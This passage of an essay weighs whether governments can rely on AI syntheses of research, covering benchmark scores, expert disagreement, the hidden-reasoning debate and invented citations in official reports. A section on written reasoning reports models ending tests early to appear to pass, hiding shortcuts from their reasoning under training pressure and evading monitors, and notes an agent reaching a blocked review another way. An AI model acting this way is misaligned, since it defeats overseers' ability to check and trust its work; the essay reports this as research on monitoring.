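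The agent's paragraph contains $n$ facts, of which the review supports $S$ and contradicts $C$. The review's conclusions contain $m$ facts, of which the agent's paragraph covers $R$. Factual precision measures how correct the paragraph is, and factual recall measures how complete it is. Both are based on counts of facts, while a screening tool's precision and recall are based on counts of studies. F1 combines factual precision and factual recall, and is low if either is low.

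Suppose a review of mentoring has four conclusions: mentoring may slightly improve attendance, the certainty of the evidence is low, mentoring makes little or no difference to exam results, and no trial followed pupils into the next school year. An AI agent writes a paragraph containing five facts.

| Fact in the agent's paragraph | Label |
|---|---|
| Mentoring may slightly improve attendance | Supported |
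| The evidence comes from randomised trials | Supported |
| The pupils were aged 11 to 16 | Supported |
| Weekly meetings work better than monthly ones | Not supported |
| Mentoring raises exam results | Contradicted |

Precision is $\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{4}{5}=0.48$. The agent covered only one of the authors' four conclusions, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is about 0.33. If the agent corrected the line on exams and added that the certainty is low, precision would rise to 0.83, recall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.79. The claim about weekly meetings would still lower its score, even if the claim were true.

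### Scores with and without the published answer

An agent with open access to the web can often find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with open access and once with a filter that blocked Cochrane's own pages, any page containing the word "Cochrane" or the review's title, and search results published after the review. They checked 150 search and browsing results by hand and found that the filter had removed every copy of the reviews but let through a few indirect leaks, such as news coverage. Before the researchers closed the gap, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also fetched one review from another database, using the review's identification number from memory.

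| System | F1, open access | F1, filtered | Conclusions with a contradicted fact, open access | Conclusions with a contradicted fact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 | 61.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 60.8% | 73.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research (100 questions) | 0.351 | 0.237 | 61.0% | 62.0% |
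| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.392 | 0.220 | 56.7% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 | 62.7% | 61.2% |
| DR Tulu | 0.175 | 0.145 | 47.8% | 44.8% |

Every system scored lower when the filter blocked the published answer, and searching then hardly helped some of them. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.300 with a filtered search and 0.332 from memory alone.

The filtered score is the better guide for a ministry when nobody has reviewed its question, because the agent has no answer to copy. If a good review exists, the open-access score is more realistic, but then an official could read the review instead. Every system except DR Tulu did worse on reviews of whether a treatment works than on other kinds of review. That is a bad sign for government use, since ministries mostly want to know what works.

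Newer models do better. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven of them, with the filter, on 185 reviews published since July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 of 0.411 (precision 0.440, recall 0.450). The other six, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Kimi K3 scored 0.323 on these reviews and 0.308 on a sample of the earlier ones, so the newer set doesn't seem much easier. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead therefore probably reflects real progress, but it may not last long, since Princeton University's live dashboard, *SciConBench*, adds the latest models from seven labs every month and tests them on newly published reviews.

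### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Officials are more likely to use a finished product than a model set up for testing. Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to Google AI Overview, which places a summary above ordinary search results, to Google AI Mode, a conversational version of the search engine, and to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. They asked each for a paragraph discussing the strengths and limits of the evidence and didn't use the filter.

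| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |

The F1 in the table can be lower than both precision and recall because the researchers calculated it for each question and then averaged the results.

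OpenEvidence did best, perhaps because it is designed for medicine. It still left out about half the facts in the reviewers' conclusions, even though the reviews were online. An official who used any of these products to look up Cochrane's conclusions would often get an incomplete answer.

### What the agents got wrong

Jung and colleagues read 30 of the conclusions closely and found that some agents misstated how certain the evidence was. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

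Other agents merged separate outcomes into one broad claim. Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote that programmes for young children with obesity reliably improve activity, diet and knowledge, as well as reducing weight. The review's matching conclusion was only that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

Some agents reversed the direction of an effect, which the researchers consider especially serious, but the example they give is probably an incomplete answer rather than a reversal. The agent o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The agent was describing one type of operation, while the reviewers' conclusion covered clot removal in general. A result that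 isn't statistically significant is also compatible with the reviewers' cautious conclusion that surgery may help.

The researchers also examined 20 logs of what the agents had searched for and read. They found faults in the final synthesis in 18 logs, but in finding or choosing sources in only six. Agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, in some cases after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Some gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Twenty logs are too few to estimate exact rates, but the pattern fits what Polzak and colleagues found when they gave models the right studies.

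### How far to trust the scores

A score of 0.411 is far below the benchmark's ceiling of 0.95, but Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling doesn't show what a second team of experts would score. They got the 0.95 by submitting the original conclusions of 100 reviews as if an agent had written them, so it shows that the scoring works when the wording is nearly identical.

A second expert team would choose different details and would sometimes disagree with the first. Suppose it writes ten facts, of which the first team's review supports seven, contradicts one and doesn't mention two, and that it covers six of the first team's ten conclusions. Its precision would be 0.63, its recall 0.60 and its F1 about 0.61. With these invented numbers, a competent expert team would score closer to GPT-6.1 Sol than to the ceiling. Nobody knows the real figure, because nobody has asked a second team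 to answer the same questions.

The labels also depend partly on judgement. Two doctors labelled a sample of facts to check the automatic judge, GPT-5.4 mini, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 69% of the precision facts (Cohen's kappa 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and 83% of the recall facts (kappa 0.66). GPT-5.4 mini matched the settled labels for 83% of the precision facts and 90% of the recall facts, and it agreed with each of the two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

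The judge sometimes rejects correct paraphrases. In one case, an agent wrote that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute respiratory or sinus infections. Both doctors thought the review supported this, but the judge rejected it because the reviewers had used different terms for the illness and its duration. The reviews' own text doesn't have this problem, which is another reason the ceiling is so high.

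Longer conclusions are more likely to contain a contradicted fact, so the share of conclusions with at least one depends on length. In the filtered test, only 4.5% of GPT-5.1's facts contradicted the review, but its paragraphs contained about 53 facts each, and 80.6% of the paragraphs had at least one contradiction. DR Tulu had a slightly higher rate per fact, 5.3%, but wrote about 16 facts per paragraph, and only 44.8% of its paragraphs had a contradiction. Small judging errors add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted, it would wrongly flag 45% of error-free paragraphs of 30 facts. Errors at that rate would inflate the figures considerably, but they wouldn't fully account for the 73.1% for o3-deep-research, whose paragraphs also had about 30 facts.

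Most of the lost precision comes from facts that the review neither supports nor contradicts, which made up 65.8% of the total in GPT-5.1's filtered answers. Many of these could be true, because the judge is given only the review's abstract and plain-language summary and can't confirm details that appear only in the full text. An agent might also cite a sound trial that came out after the reviewers finished searching but before they published. A low score therefore shows that a conclusion differs from Cochrane's, but not necessarily that it is wrong.

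### How often expert reviews disagree

Experts who review the same question separately also reach different results fairly often. In *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (2015), Useem, Brennan and colleagues matched 40 Cochrane meta-analyses on heart and circulatory disease with 40 from outside Cochrane. The two in each pair covered the same treatment and outcome and were published within five years of each other. The results conflicted in 15 pairs (37.5%). In seven of these, only one result was statistically significant. In five, the effects pointed in opposite directions, and in three, one effect was more than twice as large as the other.

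The reviewers often used different trials. Of the 344 trials in the comparison, 62.5% appeared in only one review of a pair. Two reviews of omega-3 fats and mortality, both published in 2004, shared six trials, and the Cochrane review included another 38. The non-Cochrane reviews also tended to report larger effects with less precision, so some of the disagreement probably reflects weaker methods. The reviews are old, and a comparison of two teams that both met Cochrane standards might find less disagreement.

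Experts agree much more closely when they start from the same papers and rules. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated parts of ten health reviews. Two information specialists reran the searches, and about half of the searches returned a number of records that differed from the original by more than 10%. Two other researchers received the articles that the original teams had included or excluded after reading them in full, but not the results. They selected the studies again, extracted the data and recalculated one meta-analysis per review.

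For eight of the ten results, the estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. But only one result changed in statistical significance, and none changed direction. That one changed because nobody had told the researchers that the original team excluded studies with a much longer follow-up. After the researchers investigated the discrepancies and corrected their own mistakes, five estimates still differed by more than 10%, but none differed in direction or significance. Hamilton and colleagues chose well-reported reviews with at most ten studies in the analysis, so they would probably find more disagreement among typical reviews.

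These results suggest judging machines by two different standards. SciConBench gives an agent only a question, so the agent must choose its own sources and rules, and even experts often disagree when they do that. Polzak and colleagues gave their models the reviewers' studies, which is closer to what Hamilton and colleagues did with experts. Hamilton's experts reached the same direction and significance in nine out of ten cases at the first attempt, while Polzak's best model matched 62.4% of the findings. The tasks weren't identical, and the experts had full papers where the models often had abstracts. Even so, the evidence that models were worse than experts at drawing conclusions is stronger for the 2025 models in this comparison than for the 2026 models, where it rests on the gap between 0.411 and 0.95.

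Experts can also disagree about evidence they share. According to *A new taxonomy was developed for overlap across 'overviews of systematic reviews'*, two teams summarised the meta-analyses on moving the shoulder soon after surgery on a torn tendon, and six of the meta-analyses were in both summaries. One team concluded that early movement improves the range of motion but increases the risk of another tear, while the other concluded that it does neither.

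*SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 8*, a guide for policymakers, recommends first checking whether reviews that disagree address the same question. If they don't, it recommends using the one closest to the policy decision. If they do, the next check is whether they include the same studies. Officials could do the same when a machine's conclusion differs from an expert review's, provided that the machine lists the studies it used.

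### Why experts may prefer a machine's answer

The results for OpenScholar, which Akari Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, seem more favourable. OpenScholar retrieves passages from scientific papers and writes an answer with citations. Experts compared its answers with those that other experts had written, and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time with its own small model and 70% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without OpenScholar's retrieval only 32% of the time, so the software around the model made a large difference.

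The experts favoured OpenScholar largely because its answers covered more ground, which helps an official who wants an overview of unfamiliar research. But the human answers were short responses to research questions, so the result doesn't show that experts would prefer OpenScholar to a systematic review. A preference also doesn't show that a conclusion is right. Someone comparing two answers may not notice a trial that both left out, and would have to appraise the studies to know whether the conclusion should have been "uncertain" rather than "effective".

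Ai2, an American research institute, collected similar preferences on its SciArena platform. Researchers asked a question about the scientific literature and saw two anonymous answers, then chose the better one, called a tie or rejected both. After 3,919 votes, OpenAI's o3 ranked first, ahead of the company's newer GPT-5. Such votes help developers find out which answers researchers like. The voters know their fields, but they don't carry out a review before they vote.

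Suppose one system answers that mentoring improves attendance, describes four successful programmes and explains how to run them. Another answers that the trials are too small and too different from one another to show whether mentoring works. A busy official might well prefer the first answer, but if expert reviewers had graded the quality of the evidence as very low, the second would match their conclusion more closely.

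A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. DR Tulu came last on SciConBench, although its developers had reported that it did about as well as OpenAI's research agent on other tests of long answers. Jung and colleagues attribute this partly to DR Tulu reading short extracts from papers instead of whole articles. A ministry that chose a tool because it was popular with researchers would still need to test whether the tool's conclusions are sound.

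### Overgeneralised summaries and policy briefs

A machine can also make mistakes when summarising a single paper. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. They looked for overgeneralisation, or stating a finding more broadly than the researchers did. For example, "the programme improved attendance in two Chicago schools" might become "the programme improves attendance". The change is easy to miss, but a ministry in another country could take the second sentence as a prediction about its own schools.

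Most of the models overgeneralised even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. The models are now old, but the agents that Jung and colleagues later tested made a related mistake by turning uncertain evidence into claims of effectiveness.

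Policy briefs add a further difficulty because they are supposed to make recommendations. For *SCI2POL*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a policy brief about them, mostly in *Nature* journals. They built 18 tasks, mostly from these pairs, and tested 13 models. Some tasks required a model to put sentences back in order or check a claim against the paper, while others required it to write a section of the brief or the whole brief.

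Experts who reviewed examples of machine-written briefs found that models left out important findings and methods, invented numbers or causal claims, and used language too technical or wordy for policymakers. The recommendations were often vague and poorly supported. Even advanced models had substantial room for improvement. After Wu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-27B on another 639 pairs of papers and policy documents, it outperformed the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A government could probably improve a model's briefs in the same way without buying the largest model available.

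But matching these briefs is a limited goal. Each one covers a single paper, so a model can write an excellent brief on a trial that the rest of the evidence contradicts. The researchers also wrote the briefs about their own work and may overrate its importance for policy. A model trained on such briefs could learn to make firmer recommendations than a study justifies, which would help a minister only if the study happened to be right.

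## Whether hidden reasoning is a ground for distrust

A benchmark can measure how often a system's conclusions match those of expert reviewers, but officials usually need to know whether a single answer is right. To judge that, they would want to see how the system reached the answer, and with most AI systems they can see only part of the process. The National Academy of Sciences' *An inflection point for scientific research*, which summarises a 2024 forum held with Britain's Royal Society, describes this as a challenge to the scientific method, because hidden steps make bias harder to spot and results harder to reproduce.

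### Secrecy, complexity and unfaithful explanations

A system's reasoning can be hidden because its owner keeps it secret, because nobody can interpret the computation, or because the system's explanation doesn't describe how it produced the answer, and each problem needs a different remedy.

COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed it using surveys, and that people could probably understand it if it were published. Governments can often deal with secrecy by contract. A ministry could refuse to buy a synthesis tool unless the company shows auditors its index, ranking rules and prompts.

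Disclosure helps much less when complexity is what hides the reasoning. A large language model produces each word by calculating with billions of numbers set in training. Anyone can download these numbers for an open model, but that wouldn't tell them why the model called a trial weak. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person who can't see and check all the steps that justify its result. They call it essentially opaque if no human could, which they think is true of most scientific computing.

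On this definition, the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Reading a log of 10,000 screening decisions takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds per decision. A review team could read it in just over two working weeks, but a minister's adviser could not read it in one free evening.

Rudin objects most strongly to explanations that developers add to a black box afterwards. Developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, and if the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%. Even a model that agrees closely can rely on different information. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the American data. A second model that used race could imitate the program fairly well, and people would wrongly conclude that the program used race.

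A language model can explain why it left out a study, but the explanation may not give the real reason. A tool might leave out a trial because it ranked 201st in a search that keeps 200 results. If an official asked why, the model might answer that the trial was too small. If the trial was in fact small, the answer would look convincing, and the official would not learn about the search limit.

### How much a real citation proves

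Suppose an AI system tells a ministry that text messages to parents cut absence by 10%, and cites a trial. An official checks the claim in three stages.

| Check | Result (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Does the article exist? | Yes, in a good journal |
| Does it support the claim? | No. The 10% covers only families who replied to the messages. Among all families who got them, absence fell by 4% |
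| Does it represent the evidence? | No. Five other trials of the same size found falls of 2%, 1%, 0% and 0%, and a rise of 1% |

The system cited a real article and invented nothing, but its figure was a fall of 10%, and the average across all six trials is a fall of 1%. Software can check in seconds whether a cited article exists. Somebody has to read the article to check whether it supports the claim, and somebody who knows the other trials has to check whether its result is typical.

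Human authors often fail the second check. Fu and Schneider, in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications*, cite an analysis of 28 studies in which 25.4% of citations in medical articles misrepresented their source. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a passage with ten citations would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Such errors can spread, because later authors copy a claim without reading the original. Fu and Schneider give the example of a 1980 letter on addiction in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Inaccurate citations of it may have contributed to the opioid crisis.

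A model may also cite a source it hasn't opened. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of a developer's safety tests, lists this among the behaviours that testers observed. But how models weigh sources is probably a bigger problem, since the agents in the SciConBench logs made mistakes far more often in the final synthesis than in finding or choosing sources.

### The argument from hidden reasoning

People who distrust machine synthesis because they can't see its reasoning seem to rely on an argument like this:

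1. Governments should base policy only on conclusions whose derivation somebody can assess.
2. Nobody can assess the derivation of a machine synthesis.
3. Therefore, governments should not base policy on machine syntheses.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

There are good reasons to accept the first premise. Officials who can follow a derivation may find a mistake before the policy fails, and opponents of the policy can challenge the evidence. Officials can also adapt the result to what they know. Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but many may not know that the program leaves it out. Similarly, officials in a district that has just cut its school buses can't tell how far to adjust an estimate of mentoring's effect on attendance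 unless they know how the pupils in the trials got to school.

### Reliability without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London challenged this kind of premise in 2019, writing about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. But they had a persuasive explanation of why radical mastectomy should work. They thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials later showed that this was false.

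London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, testing whether something works matters more than explaining it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy without bringing some other benefit. But he would restrict an opaque system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, so a good score for screening drug trials would not justify using a tool to write conclusions about schools.

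Durán and Formanek defend a similar view of computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can check every step. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine is a reason to expect another good one tomorrow, while a lucky cup from a bad machine is not.

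They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the software does the intended calculation and comparing its results with observations
- robustness analysis, which means seeing whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of similar methods, including their failures
- expert knowledge of the assumptions and of what range of results is plausible

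Durán and Formanek consider validation a stronger source than expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They also want reasons to think that each source is reliable. A high benchmark score would mean little if the benchmark's answers came from careless reviews.

Their example of robustness compares two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and the other populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5–10% more of the population infected. Researchers therefore had more reason to trust the timing than the exact size. A ministry could treat machine syntheses the same way. If three differently built systems all found that mentoring helps, but estimated the gain at one, three and six days, it could have some confidence that mentoring helps and much less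 in any one figure.

The case for reliance gets stronger as the systems improve. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. But many of these systems will be black boxes, so doctors could have a duty to follow advice they can't explain to the patient. A minister in that position would have to defend advice in parliament without being able to explain it.

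### Rudin's reply

Rudin has worked on predictions in healthcare, criminal justice and energy, and has yet to find a high-stakes decision that needed a black box. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments could ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

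Most of this evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Rudin's finding doesn't carry over directly to research synthesis, because no three-rule model could read 28 studies of truancy. The proposed rule still applies, since AI systems differ in how much of their process people can inspect. One tool may write a summary in a single step, while another logs each decision and calculates the average with ordinary statistical code. If both are equally accurate, a ministry should choose the tool with the log. London could agree, since he objects to giving up accuracy and this choice wouldn't require it.

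Other philosophers of medicine have turned London's phrase against him, arguing that a preference for accurate black boxes could be the lethal prejudice. A less accurate system that doctors can interpret, they argue, may sometimes help patients more than a more accurate one that doctors misread. Researchers could test whether this applies to policy by giving some officials a logged synthesis and others an opaque one, then comparing their decisions.

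Rudin also describes how, during the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a company's secret model that rated dangerously polluted air as good. Outsiders could tell that the model had failed, because other models gave different ratings and people saw ash on their cars, but they could not find out why. An error in a synthesis of truancy research produces no such obvious signs.

### How long it takes to build a record

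Suppose a ministry wants to be 95% confident that a system's conclusions are right at least 95% of the time. If a system is right with probability $r$ on each question, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets $n$ questions right in a row is $r^n$. For a system that is right exactly 95% of the time:

$$0.95^{58}\approx 0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

The ministry would therefore need 59 conclusions with no mistakes, and more if the system made any. If the ministry acted on ten major syntheses a year and learned five years later whether each was right, it would wait almost 11 years for the first 59 results.

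By then, the developer would have replaced the model many times. Fu and Schneider warn that the behaviour of hosted models can drift within days or months as companies update them, so a record may describe a system that no longer exists. A policy's results can also be hard to interpret. If attendance rises after a mentoring scheme starts, the scheme may not be the cause. Some decisions, such as how to respond to a new virus, have no close precedents.

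Researchers can build a record much faster by comparing a system with expert reviews, because they can run hundreds of questions in a few days. However, that record measures agreement with experts and provides little information about cases where the experts are wrong. Durán and Formanek accept that their approach is harder to apply when data are scarce. They write that validation is difficult in climate science, so the justification for a simulation comes largely from expert knowledge.

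Expert syntheses don't have a long record of this kind either. Nobody seems to have counted how often policies based on Campbell reviews succeeded. Governments rely on these reviews largely because readers can examine the method. A more defensible first premise may therefore be that governments need either a good record on similar questions or a derivation that somebody can assess. A machine synthesis might have a good enough record on a narrow drug question, but on an unusual question in social policy it would probably need a derivation that somebody can assess.

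### How much of the experts' reasoning is visible

According to the second premise, nobody can assess how a machine synthesis reached its conclusion. This is largely true of a typical chatbot answer, but much less true of a pipeline such as AutoSynthesis, which logs a reason for every paper it rejects on full reading. The truancy review gives no individual reasons for most of its roughly 8,000 exclusions, so a machine could be more transparent at that stage than the experts were.

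London argues that doctors' judgement depends on a network of neurons that nobody else can inspect, and that their explanation of a decision may be a rationalisation. Reviewers' explanations may be rationalisations too. GRADE requires them to justify a lower certainty grade in writing, but readers can't tell whether they chose the grade first and found the justification later.

Hidden reasoning often doesn't matter. If the reason recorded in a log is that a study had no comparison group, a reader can open the study and check. Whether that reason is true doesn't depend on what went on inside the model or the reviewer.

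The argument from hidden reasoning seems to depend on two meanings of "assess". If assessing a synthesis means following every calculation that produced it, nobody can assess a machine synthesis. But nobody can follow what happens in an expert's brain either, so a rule against trusting syntheses we can't assess would also exclude those written by experts. The rule is more reasonable if assessing means checking each step from the studies to the conclusion, but people can do that for a well-documented machine pipeline. Under either meaning, the argument doesn't justify rejecting all machine synthesis while accepting expert synthesis.

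Some steps remain hard to check even with a good log. The log has no entry for a study that the tool never retrieved. If the tool writes that the trials conflict too much to support a firm conclusion, a reader can't confirm this from any single paper. Fixed criteria such as GRADE's help, because a reader can check them one at a time.

Fu and Schneider suggest another aid for the literature sections of papers and grant applications. Authors would submit a map of the argument, showing which sources support or oppose each claim. An editor could use a language model to regenerate the supporting text from the cited sources, then check whether the argument still held, even if the wording had changed. To detect cherry-picking, the editor could compare answers to the same question drawn from several samples of the literature. Ministries could ask for the same kind of map, although Fu and Schneider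 only propose the idea and report no tests of it.

Experts have some advantages that a log can't provide. A parliamentary committee can call a reviewer back three years later and ask about a judgement. It can also ask a model, but the model may have been updated several times by then, and it will write a new answer that may have little to do with how it reached the original one. Reviewers also have a reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to be careful.

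Experts also differ from one another, so their mistakes can partly cancel out. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$$

If a model repeats its mistakes each time an official asks the same question, the majority of three answers is still right only 80% of the time, but the agreement may make the official more confident. Many ministries using the same model could also share its errors. Combining the answers of real experts helps less than the calculation suggests, because they read the same journals and learn the same methods. Officials could recover some of the benefit by using models from different companies, though these learn from much of the same text.

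### Whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The evidence is mixed on whether that text reliably shows how they reached the answer. If it did, it would remove much of the worry about complexity.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint about the answer to some questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The model is now old, but a similar problem could arise in a ministry. If an official mentioned in the prompt that the minister favours mentoring, this could sway the model towards mentoring, while its reasoning discussed only the trials.

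Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that ended software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

Developers can damage this source of evidence by how they train a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

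If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 11 of the 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the 126. Anyone who judged the model by how often it discussed shortcuts would have thought it was improving.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. But in a comparable run, after Google stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Similarly, the OpenAI research found that penalising another model's reasoning made shortcuts less common but did not end them, and the model stopped discussing them.

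Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning, and the more control a model has, the less its reasoning can reassure a reader. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

Shortcuts may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Fewer shortcuts would make a synthesis safer to use, but wouldn't show that the model's written reasoning is complete. Most of these experiments didn't involve research synthesis, where a model might judge a trial by its abstract while implying that it had read the whole paper. A ministry can ask a supplier whether training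 penalised the model's reasoning, and it shouldn't treat reasoning that mentions no shortcuts as proof that there were none.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A company can get people to trust its tool more without making the tool deserve more trust, for example by adding neat citations or a fluent account of the reasoning. Rudin gives an example from image recognition, where developers often use maps to show which parts of a picture a model used. For one photograph of a dog, the map that supposedly explained the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". People who saw only the first map might have trusted the model more without learning anything about how it worked. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and reject a well-tested tool merely because they can't follow its calculations.

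People who want governments to rely on machine synthesis need to show that the tool can be trusted, by publishing either test results for the current version on questions like the ministry's or a record of its steps that outsiders can check against the studies. If they offer agreement between several systems as evidence, they should also show that the systems don't make the same mistakes.

To justify distrust on the ground that a model's computation is hidden, opponents need evidence that the hidden steps lead to errors that neither testing nor a check of the record would catch, and that experts do better by the same standard. The experiments on written reasoning are a start, because they show that a model can leave out something that changed its answer, but they don't show how often this happens in policy research.

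If a system says that its conclusion rests mainly on one trial, either side could test this by removing the trial and rerunning the synthesis several times, because the answers vary from run to run. If the conclusion stays equally firm, the trial probably wasn't the real reason for it.

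## Whether human checking makes machine summaries safe for official use

The review organisations allow AI as long as people oversee it, and most supporters of machine synthesis also expect somebody to check the output. But checking protects a government only if the checker finds the mistakes. In several recent cases, governments published reports with faults that outsiders found by doing little more than searching for titles.

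### Invented sources in official reports

In May 2025, a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic illness in children. A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, published by the American news site NOTUS, reported that seven of the commission's more than 500 sources didn't seem to exist. NOTUS's reporters had contacted the supposed authors. One of them, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, had not written the paper on teenagers' anxiety that carried her name, and the journal issue in the footnote contained no such article. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counts four invented papers and three real ones that the commission misdescribed.

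NOTUS also found real studies that didn't support the claims they were cited for. The commission cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the reviewers had compared antidepressants only with each other and with a placebo. The commission also cited a study of college students to support a claim about children's sleep.

The White House blamed "formatting issues", and officials replaced all seven sources. NOTUS reported in a second article that some of the new references were no better. To support the claim about therapy, officials cited an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who pointed out that it covered only adults. They seem to have looked for real papers to cite without checking whether the report's claims were true. Some of these claims were true. For example, the original report put anxiety symptoms among teenagers at 20–25% and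 depressive symptoms at 15–20%, and the real source that replaced the invented one gives 21% and 17%.

Nobody in the government confirmed that AI was used. Tuquero writes that the White House press secretary referred the question to the health department, which didn't reply to PolitiFact. Experts inferred AI use from the invented papers and from "oaicite", a marker of OpenAI's software, in some web addresses, according to the Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprinted Washington Post story. The misread studies are weaker evidence of AI use, because people misread studies too.

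The consultancy Deloitte eventually admitted using AI in its review of Australia's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the review. After Deloitte delivered the report in July 2025, an academic, Chris Rudge, noticed that it cited sources that didn't exist. The department's *Documents released under FOI* include a journalist's list of these sources, including two books falsely attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Deloitte had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title, to support a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument.

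Deloitte first told the employment department that staff had transcribed some citations badly. In a later letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) said that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It also accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The employment department, which had approved AI tools only for analysing computer code, complained that nobody had told it about this use of AI. According to Fortune (2025), the corrected report no longer contained invented quotations from a federal judge. Deloitte's chief executive apologised, and the firm refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, as CFO Dive reported.

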